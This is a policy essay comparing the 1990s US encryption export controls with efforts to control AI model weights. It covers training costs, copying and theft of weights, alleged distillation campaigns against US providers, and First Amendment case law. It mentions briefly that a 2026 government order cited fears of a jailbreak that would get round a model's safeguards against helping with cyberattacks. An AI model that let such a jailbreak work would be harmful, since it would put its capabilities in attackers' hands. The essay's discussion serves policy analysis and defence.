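# What the crypto wars imply for controlling AI models, weights and algorithms

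## What happened in the crypto wars, and why is AI compared with them?

The crypto wars were a long dispute in the United States over who may use, sell and publish strong encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to limit the spread of encryption, and in the 1990s the FBI and the White House sided with it. Academic cryptographers, software companies and civil-liberties groups opposed them. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history for the think tank New America, dates the open conflict from 1993. The government's efforts began earlier, in the 1970s, and it gave up most of its controls in January 2000. People now cite the episode as a precedent in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI model, like an encryption program, is software with civilian and military uses that can cross a border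 as a file.

### Encryption and keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret value, can restore it. An encryption algorithm is the procedure that combines the key with the message to scramble it. The algorithm can be public without harm as long as the key stays secret. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm can still try every possible key, so security depends on how many possible keys there are. Engineers measure key length in bits (binary digits). A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the eavesdropper's work.

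The doubling adds up quickly. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and by the estimate of Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, a personal computer of 1992 could get through them in a month or so. A 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or roughly 65,000, times as long: on the same machine, more than five thousand years. (This assumes a well-designed algorithm with no shortcut, and an eavesdropper with only one computer. The NSA had rather more.)

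### Weights, training and compute

A modern AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, are enough to run it. A developer trains a model by feeding it very large amounts of text or other data and adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs improve. The weights don't change when the model runs, and the computer just uses them to calculate an answer to a question.

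Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token of text (a word or piece of a word), and running the model takes two. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Producing a thousand-token answer with the finished model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, or thirty billion times less. Encryption has no comparable computation-heavy first stage, since a competent programmer can write a working version from a published algorithm.

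Developers release models in two main ways. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet without receiving the weights. A frontier model has general capabilities at or near the highest available at the time, and may be open-weight or hosted.

### From public-key cryptography to the rules of 2000

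After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of cryptographic equipment were military, and the US government classified all of it as munitions, whatever its purpose. This mattered because the country had two export licensing systems. The State Department licensed munitions sale by sale, and exporters had to name the product and the final customer. The Commerce Department had looser rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and it considered foreign availability, meaning whether comparable products were available from suppliers outside US control. The munitions law had no such test. As Diffie and Landau point out, officials could refuse a licence even when the buyer could probably get similar equipment elsewhere.

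In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand by some safe route. They described a pair of linked keys. Anyone could use the public key to lock a message, but only the holder of the private key could unlock it, so strangers could write to each other securely over an open network. In 1977 three mathematicians at MIT built a practical system on this idea and named it RSA, after their initials. That same year the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, which used a 56-bit key, for its own sensitive but unclassified data.

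Commercial demand for encryption grew in the 1980s as companies connected their computers. By January 1991 Congress was considering a draft anti-terrorism bill in which Senator Joe Biden had inserted a passage calling on communications companies to ensure that the government could obtain readable text when the law allowed. The proposal did not become law. That year Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted email and files with keys far longer than the export rules permitted. Zimmermann (1991), in *Why I Wrote PGP*, compared unencrypted email to postcards. Opening paper letters takes labour, so governments did it only in important cases, whereas a computer can search everybody's email for keywords. He hoped that people would encrypt their email as routinely as they use envelopes, so that nobody would look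 suspicious for encrypting it.

People had uploaded PGP only to American sites, but users abroad soon had it, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code, the text programmers write, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a file. The government had never claimed that it could stop printed code at the border. It dropped the case early in 1996 without giving a reason. Foster, in *The Gutenberg Loophole*, credits the book with ending the case and setting a precedent that the Constitution protects code as expression. The second claim goes too far, because no court ruled in the case. Diffie and Landau also connect the book with the government's retreat, but they infer this from the timing.

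The White House proposed the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993, while that investigation was under way. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and two federal agencies would together hold a copy of each chip's key. The government's standards agency received 320 comments on the proposal, two of them favourable. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T showed that users could get round the mechanism that gave the government access, and the chip found few buyers. The administration spent the next few years promoting versions in which approved private companies would hold the keys, with no more success.

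Late in 1996 an executive order moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. The State Department's licensing staff moved too, so observers expected little change in practice. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had meanwhile sued for the right to publish an encryption program online without a licence. He won on free-speech grounds in a federal district court in 1996 and in the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel. The rehearing never took place because the government issued new rules and persuaded the court that they made the dispute moot.

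Vice President Al Gore announced those rules on 16 September 1999, and the Commerce Department issued them on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export retail encryption products of any key length after a one-time government review. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the department. Exports to sanctioned countries and many sales to foreign governments remained restricted.

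### Four instruments

The government used at least four instruments to control encryption. They had different purposes, and some fared worse than others, so "encryption controls" did not succeed or fail as a single policy.

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, program or piece of technical knowledge to a foreign person or country. By refusing licences for strong encryption products, officials hoped to delay the spread of encryption abroad and keep foreign communications readable. The amount of encrypted traffic mattered as much as the strength of the encryption. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment must decide in a fraction of a second whether to record a message. An encrypted message stands out and is worth recording when few people use encryption. Once many people do, even weak encryption makes it harder to choose which messages to record,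 and fills the interceptor's disks. Intelligence agencies therefore had good reason to care about the encryption that Microsoft or Lotus built into ordinary office software, even if a careful spy could find a strong program elsewhere.

Key escrow was meant to serve a different group, the police. The government or its agent would hold a copy of the keys that unlock encrypted data, so the public would get strong encryption and investigators with legal authority would keep their access. Clipper was the best-known attempt. Later the administration offered companies looser export rules if they built escrow into their software, using export licensing to pursue a domestic policing goal.

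The NSA sought to review cryptography research so that it could control the knowledge itself, before anyone had made a product. It wanted a power like the one the Department of Energy claimed over atomic secrets, under which information is classified from the moment it is created. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' association that a talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers could break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The agency then hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily submit papers to the NSA.

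The last of the four instruments, and the least visible, was pressure on products and standards. The government used the market to influence the encryption that companies built into their products by default, while Congress never passed a law telling Americans which ciphers they could use domestically. In a 1992 deal, the government promised quick export approval for products that used two particular algorithms with keys of at most 40 bits. It also promised to buy large numbers of Clipper devices, hoping that private buyers would follow. Export licensing also had a large influence on these defaults. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a separate domestic version cost extra, so many customers in the United States got the weaker export version.

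### Two readings of the outcome

On one reading, the record proves that controls on software cannot work. Kehl and colleagues set out the evidence. In June 1999, a George Washington University survey counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing cryptographic products, in nearly 70 countries, and found their quality on average comparable to that of American ones. Schneier (1999) recalls in *International Cryptography* that the administration first maintained that no foreign products existed and then, when surveys found hundreds, that they were no good. A 1998 study hostile to the controls projected that they would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, but nobody measured the actual loss. A more concrete harm emerged in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could still force some browsers and servers to fall back on the weak export-grade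 keys of the 1990s.

The rival reading is that the controls were meant to delay strong encryption in mass-market products, and did so for years. Its best-known statement comes from Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy. They wrote that it had "succeeded for forty of those years", out of fifty, and that in 2000 only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications had cryptographic protection. Kehl and colleagues also supply evidence for this view, though they think the campaigners were right. They describe the government's motive as delaying the spread of strong encryption abroad, and they report that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus shipped foreign versions with weakened encryption or none.

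The figure of forty years makes the policy look more effective than it was. For much of that time hardly any civilians wanted encryption, and banning exports of a product with few foreign customers does not achieve much. The harder test began in the 1980s, when businesses and individuals started to want it. Diffie and Landau add that uptake was also slow because encryption is difficult to build into a communication system and brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it. Still, people did use the weakened products, so it seems well established that the controls caused some delay during the 1990s. Nobody knows how many years it lasted, because we can't observe how the decade would have gone without the controls.

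Much of the disagreement is about what the controls were for. From 1991, anyone willing to take some trouble could encrypt messages with PGP, but the security built into everyday products stayed weak for most of the decade. The controls therefore failed if the aim was to deny strong encryption to a determined opponent, but worked fairly well if it was to keep most ordinary traffic readable for a while longer.

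Diffie and Landau give both technical and political reasons for the government's retreat on export controls in 1999. The internet had made the movement of information harder to control, and open-source software came from scattered volunteers, with no accountable manufacturer for officials to deal with. A bill to lift most of the controls had also passed five House committees and was on its way to the floor, with 258 sponsors by the end. The administration changed the rules itself so that the bill would not take away its discretion. Gore was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. The armed forces wanted to buy cheap commercial software with decent security, which companies would not build if they could not export it. If lobbying and an election were a large part of the reason for the retreat, the ease of copying files cannot be the whole explanation, and a control with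 fewer commercial opponents might have lasted longer.

### How AI entered the comparison

The comparison with AI goes back at least to 2018, when "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" suggested that controls on AI might by default come to resemble those on cryptography. Machine-learning researchers were then publishing much of their work openly, some of it with code. The report raised the question of whether they should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons, and whether AI hardware could include features that prevent copying or restrict access. The first idea resembled the NSA's approaches to researchers during the crypto wars, and the second resembled the Clipper chip.

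By 2024 the encryption story had become standard background. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on AI models in military surveillance and targeting, mentions the 1990s liberalisation alongside chip controls and argues that AI consists largely of familiar subsystems, many of which existing rules already cover. Two 2026 papers that apply the history to AI policy disagree about whether the encryption controls worked. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) holds that they failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and that open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) counts them among the successes of export policy, arguing that they slowed the spread of encryption to hostile states. It makes this claim in one line of a list and gives no figures, so it adds little to the evidence in Diffie and Landau.

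The comparison entered daily politics on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Relying on Anthropic's account, Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

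According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, who argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, this was the first time the United States had applied such controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. The government said it was concerned about a possible "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that keep a model from helping with cyberattacks. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, wrote that the administration was treating AI like weapons, and Richman (2026), in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast*, uses nearly the same words about encryption policy in the 1990s. One practical difference is that Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users in every country because they were hosted models, while neither Zimmermann nor the government could disable PGP once people abroad had copies.

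## Can trained weights be controlled if mathematics cannot?

Critics of the June 2026 order against Anthropic soon revived the crypto wars slogan "you can't ban math." An encryption algorithm is mathematics, and a trained model is too, in a sense, because it turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Power's *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics* lists the order with the Clipper chip and proposals to make 3D printers block the printing of gun parts. The security company Corgea recalls that activists in the 1990s printed the RSA algorithm on T-shirts, since it took only a few lines of code, and wearing one through an airport technically counted as exporting a weapon.

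The slogan combines three claims. People elsewhere can rediscover an idea, so suppressing it in one country achieves little. Anyone who has a file can copy it, so nobody can recall it. And only law-abiding people obey a ban, so it handicaps them without stopping criminals or hostile states. By the 1990s, all three were largely true of encryption algorithms. For weights, the answer differs by claim and also depends on whether anyone outside the developer already has a copy.

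### Making a cipher and making a model

A competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description alone. Even if the US government had stopped every American program from leaving the country, hundreds of foreign products would still have been available.

Ideas about AI spread in much the same way. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers), several other developers had their own within months. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and rivals learn where to look just from hearing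 that something works.

But knowing how to train a frontier model doesn't give anyone the model. A developer still has to pay for its own chips, data, experienced staff and very large training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million. The estimate rests on xAI's rather vague public statements, so it could be well off. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

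At the low end, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a figure of $5.576 million for its V3 model in December 2024, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. Grok 4 took almost ninety times as many chip-hours. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, though it is often quoted as the cost of building V3. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

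It probably leaves out most of the cost. Before a final run, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate training data and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared final-run spending with R&D compute spending at three companies, using stock-market filings for the two Chinese ones and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column below is the product of their figures.

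| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

If DeepSeek divided its spending in similar proportions, the compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is a guess based on estimates for three other companies, each with wide error bars. It also leaves out salaries, which made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of frontier models in an older study by Epoch AI.

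Frontier AI companies' total budgets are now far larger. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Much of this money goes on serving customers, so neither figure is the cost of a model. Still, staying at the frontier requires spending on this scale, which writing an encryption program never did.

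So the first claim holds for the methods of AI, but for the weights it holds only among organisations with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to spend, including several Chinese companies. Power emphasises that Zhipu AI, the Beijing company also known as Z.ai, reported on 28 June 2026, sixteen days after Mythos was suspended, that its latest model came close to Mythos at finding security bugs. Power concludes that the capability had "walked out the door" in that time. But training such a model takes longer than sixteen days, so Zhipu must have begun well before the suspension. If its own test results are right, a well-funded rival was already close behind. That is a good argument about foreign availability, but it is little evidence of what people without Zhipu's budget could do.

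### Copying a finished model

The second claim fits weights much better. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at two bytes each, is a 2.1-terabyte file. A one-gigabit line carries 125 million bytes a second, so the transfer takes four hours and forty minutes. Engineers often shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, at some loss of quality. At half a byte per weight, the transfer takes an hour and ten minutes. These times are the same whether the training run cost $5 million or $500 million.

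Whoever receives the copy needs hardware to run it. The full-size file would fill the memory of at least 27 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the shrunken one would fit on seven. That is a real expense for a private person, but a small one beside the cost of training. (PGP ran on any home computer.)

Weights are therefore expensive to make and cheap to copy, whereas a cipher is cheap to make and to copy. This means control by a government or company can work before the weights are released or stolen, while a single organisation holds them on machines it can guard. Afterwards, anyone with a copy can make more, as with PGP in 1991. Whether a US court would let the government forbid publication is a separate question about free speech.

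Release also ends the developer's control over what the model does. *Politicians can't change math* (2024), an essay on California's SB 1047, describes releasing a model as giving someone a big mathematical function that they can then change. The bill, which the governor later vetoed, would have required developers to give assurances that a model lacked hazardous capabilities even after others had altered up to a quarter of its weights. According to the essay, no developer of an open-weight model could honestly promise that, and lawmakers can't legislate the difficulty away. The point seems right but is narrower than the title suggests, because it concerns promises about weights that are already public, not whether a developer can keep weights private.

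### Theft

A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model gets the result of the whole investment at once. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. A summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack. The report sets out five levels of security to match attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped state agencies. Its advice includes keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people near them, running programmes against disloyal insiders and testing the defences with outside experts.

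The size of the file makes it easier to protect. An encryption program fits on a floppy disk or, as MIT Press showed, in a book. If a company limits the outgoing traffic of the machines that hold its weights to ten megabits a second, the 2.1-terabyte file would take more than nineteen days to transfer, and even the shrunken version would take almost five. That gives the company time to notice the leak. The limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the advice covers people as well as networks.

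Alec Muffett, a veteran security engineer, thinks trying to secure model weights is futile. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, he compares weights with the source code of Unix, AT&T's operating system. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T supplied it under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored these, and secretly copied and hoarded the code for about twenty years. Around 1995 Linux, a free alternative, became good enough to replace Unix, and most commercial versions of Unix died out. Muffett thinks AI is going the same way, but faster. Less than two years passed between the first leak of a big company's proprietary model and hobbyists running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers.

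His examples are real, but they don't show that a company can't guard a file. AT&T handed its source code to universities all over the world. The leak was apparently of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and Meta had also sent those weights to outside researchers. The 671-billion-parameter models came from DeepSeek, which gave them away. None of these cases involved weights that only the developer held. Linux was a rewrite by people who needed little more than time and ordinary computers, so it is a case of rediscovery, where training costs make the biggest difference.

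Muffett's argument about business is stronger. He accepts that RAND's advice is good security practice, but argues that companies that rely on secrecy and regulation will lose to companies that publish and move fast. He may be right, but that wouldn't reassure a government worried about one dangerous model in the wrong hands next year.

### Distillation

An outsider can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. In a small-scale example described in a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.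 The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

A provider can keep a model's weights secret and still give away some of what they contain, because customers pay for the model's outputs and could use any useful answer to train another model. Encryption avoids this problem because cryptographers design a good cipher so that its output reveals nothing useful. An eavesdropper can collect scrambled messages for years without learning the key.

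Distillation is also ordinary practice. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes the White House science adviser calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The dispute is about competitors who distil a provider's models in breach of its terms. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI wrote to a House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was using such techniques to "free-ride" on American work.

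Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed eleven days later with more detail. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it found that the developers used resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

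Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It says the data in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check the evidence Anthropic describes. Anthropic later added a fourth campaign, of 28.8 million exchanges, which it attributed to operators connected with Alibaba. SCSP, a Washington think tank, takes the threat seriously, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* labels all these figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

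The US government made its own accusation in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies name six companies, say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation.

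At least one passage is careless. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but they include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong.

Beijing has rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures", according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used output from Moonshot's Kimi to generate early training data for one of its own models. The Reuters review is the best independent evidence on the Chinese side because it relies on what Chinese researchers wrote about their own work. It shows that the practice is common, but not how much of the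 fraud and volume that Anthropic alleges took place.

Accounts differ on how much the distillers gained. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models, while two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, analyzed Anthropic's numbers in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that the other two companies' traffic might come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training noticeably. But he doubts that distillation was crucial, because the best models now also learn by reinforcement, which requires a model to generate its own attempts at tasks and be scored on the results.

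Epoch AI reaches a similar view in a different way. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a test of competition mathematics, compared with R1's 79.8 percent, while the version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of several for broad abilities, probably less than ten, and by much more for a narrow skill.

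Providers can make distillation harder but cannot stop it. The agencies advise them to check customers' identities, watch for accounts that run day and night, and quietly give suspects varied answers or a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Some buyers get round these measures by buying logs of legitimate customers' conversations. Lambert thinks closing every route is almost impossible as long as companies sell access to their best models through an interface for programmers, and he doesn't expect any leading developer to stop soon.

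### Who obeys a ban

The third claim was about right for encryption. A drug dealer who wanted PGP could download it without applying for a licence, while Microsoft and Lotus weakened their products for customers abroad. Corgea applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that attackers "were never going to be the ones filing for the export license".

With a hosted model, however, the attacker depends on a supplier who does obey. The companies that can train a frontier model have offices, investors and enormous data centres, and when Anthropic complied in June 2026, criminals lost access along with everyone else. Corgea concedes that a served model has "a real chokepoint", and that a restriction is therefore more enforceable than it ever was for encryption.

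A control of this kind still misses foreign developers, who don't have to obey an American order, and customers who lie about who they are. If Anthropic's account is accurate, three of China's best-known AI companies got around its ban on sales to the country.

The harm to defenders is harder to judge. Power reports that more than 100 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter against the suspension, because security teams use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. A ban hurts only defenders if attackers can download a model that is about as good. Otherwise both sides lose the tool, and the result depends on which side benefited more from it.

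### How long the cost barrier lasts

High training costs limit who can train a model of a given ability only for a time, because researchers keep reducing the compute needed by improving the architecture, data and training procedure. The usual estimate is that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. A later estimate is about sixfold, with wide uncertainty. Some estimates for developers who are catching up, and can learn from existing models, range from 16-fold to 60-fold. All these estimates come from fitting trends to models whose training compute is itself often a guess.

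The differences matter a great deal after a few years. Suppose that a certain ability costs $100 million in training compute today and that chip prices stay the same:

| Years from now | Cost at 3 times a year | Cost at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |

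After four years, the price has fallen from one that only large companies can pay to one that a small firm, or at the faster rate a determined individual, could afford. The catch-up rates can't hold for that long, since a sixtyfold fall each year would bring the price down to about eight dollars. They may describe the first year or so after a breakthrough, when followers have most to copy. R1 appeared a few months after o1 and, by Epoch's speculative estimate, took about a tenth of the compute.

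The training costs of two actual models also give a rough check on the rates in the table. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million to train V3, which does at least as well on standard tests. That means the cost fell by a factor of about five per year, which is near the higher of the two rates. This is only one pair of models, and the companies surely counted costs differently.

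Meanwhile, the companies that made the $100 million model use the same improvements and spend more as well, so the frontier keeps advancing. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference, since most new ideas help the leaders too. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has not closed steadily so far. By SCSP's approximate readings of an index that combines many benchmarks, the American lead was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. Future gaps will depend heavily on chip supply.

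Someone who obtained a sound cipher with a 128-bit key in the 1990s had all the secrecy they needed, and gained nothing from longer keys. A stolen or distilled model, by contrast, loses its competitive value as better ones appear, so a control that only delays rivals can preserve a lead for as long as the leader keeps advancing. Delay works much less well against a specific danger. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so when it is four years out of date, and by then many more people will be able to afford to train one like it.

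## Does the First Amendment protect publishing weights?

Nobody can recall weights once they are online, so the US government could stop an open release only by forbidding it in advance. The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and American judges are most suspicious of bans on speech before publication. Daniel Bernstein used this argument against the encryption controls in the 1990s, with some success. The argument can help someone who wants to publish weights only if releasing a very long list of numbers counts as speech, and lawyers disagree about that.

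### How a judge would approach it

A judge first asks whether the First Amendment applies at all. Almost any act can express something, but most acts aren't speech in the legal sense. An arsonist may mean the fire as a protest, but arson laws still raise no free-speech problem. If a law restricts only acts that don't count as speech, the government needs only a rational reason for it and nearly always wins.

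If the law does restrict speech, the judge asks what it is aimed at. A law aimed at the content of speech faces "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show a compelling need and restrict no more speech than that need requires. A law that limits speech only as a side effect of regulating something else, such as what a program does when it runs, faces "intermediate scrutiny". The government then needs an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires. Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny and often win under intermediate scrutiny.

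Requiring people to get permission before they speak is also a prior restraint, which courts seldom allow, even where the government could lawfully punish the speaker afterwards. An official who can refuse a licence for vague reasons, with no deadline and no prompt review by a judge, can silence people without ever having to justify it. Few people object when exporters of machine tools face such a system. But if publishing weights is speech, a rule requiring an export licence to publish them is open to serious legal challenge.

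### What the encryption cases held

Between 1999 and 2001, three federal appeals courts ruled on whether computer code is speech. Each court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its region, or "circuit". In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about 3D-printed guns, the Third Circuit reviewed all three rulings and found that they protect code less than campaigners usually claim.

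Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish its source code or the academic paper describing it (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The district court ruled for him on both, and it also treated object code as speech. Object code is the ones and zeros that a computer translates source code into so it can run the program, and people rarely read it.

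The Ninth Circuit panel was more cautious. Its majority found that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state ideas exactly so that colleagues can test them. It gave no opinion on object code, because the record contained no evidence that anyone used it to express ideas. A dissenting judge thought source code was a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics sometimes showed it to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it has no legal force, but judges and campaigners still cite it.

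In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The judges didn't ask how people used the professor's code. They treated its function as relevant only at the next step, when they chose intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

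*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about a program for unlocking DVDs, which the defendant had posted online as both source and object code. The Second Circuit held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech, and that what a program conveys to its user is only sometimes protected. It presumed protection for code that one programmer shares with another, in either form. But the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an injunction against the defendant, because the law was directed at the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not at the information it conveyed to other programmers.

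No appeals court left a binding ruling that the encryption controls were unconstitutional, and in the one case where judges worked through every step of the analysis, the publisher lost. Rozenshtein thinks the slogan "code is speech" overstates *Bernstein*, which he reads to mean only that something can be code and still be speech.

### The Third Circuit's test for code

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to provide anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence with digital instructions that could program a printer to make a gun. The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, sued and argued that all computer code is speech.

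On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously rejected that argument. The judges held that code can be speech but is also functional by nature, so anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent gets no protection. They rejected the comparison with a musical score because writing or playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something without expressing anything. They added that laws against spreading ransomware don't violate the Constitution merely because someone wrote the ransomware.

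The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information, and that information is speech. They relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about the sale of doctors' prescription records, in which the justices remarked that creating and spreading information is speech. The Third Circuit replied that the justices struck down the law in that case because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. The Third Circuit instead compared the files to aeronautical charts. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit had distinguished such a chart, which it considered a technical tool like a compass, from a book about mushrooms, which it considered pure expression.

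Under the resulting test, a judge must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it in context, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The opinion doesn't rank these factors or explain what to do when they conflict.

The judges also didn't apply the test to the gun files, because the complaint contained too few facts. It listed file types without explaining which of them could program a printer or what information they contained, so the judges couldn't tell which files the law restricted, though it plainly didn't restrict a text file about firearms legislation. To show that the files were expressive, the plaintiffs had asserted only that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. They had declined the district court's offer to let them add facts. The appeals court therefore dismissed the case without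 deciding whether design files for guns are speech, which level of scrutiny would apply, or whether New Jersey had imposed a prior restraint.

Observers read the result in opposite ways. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes it as improving technology companies' chances, because the court accepted that code can be speech. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to take the case, describes it as a break with 25 years of agreement among appeals courts. The difference may be small for a company with good evidence of expressive use, but it matters more for weights, where that evidence is harder to find.

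### Weights as machine instructions

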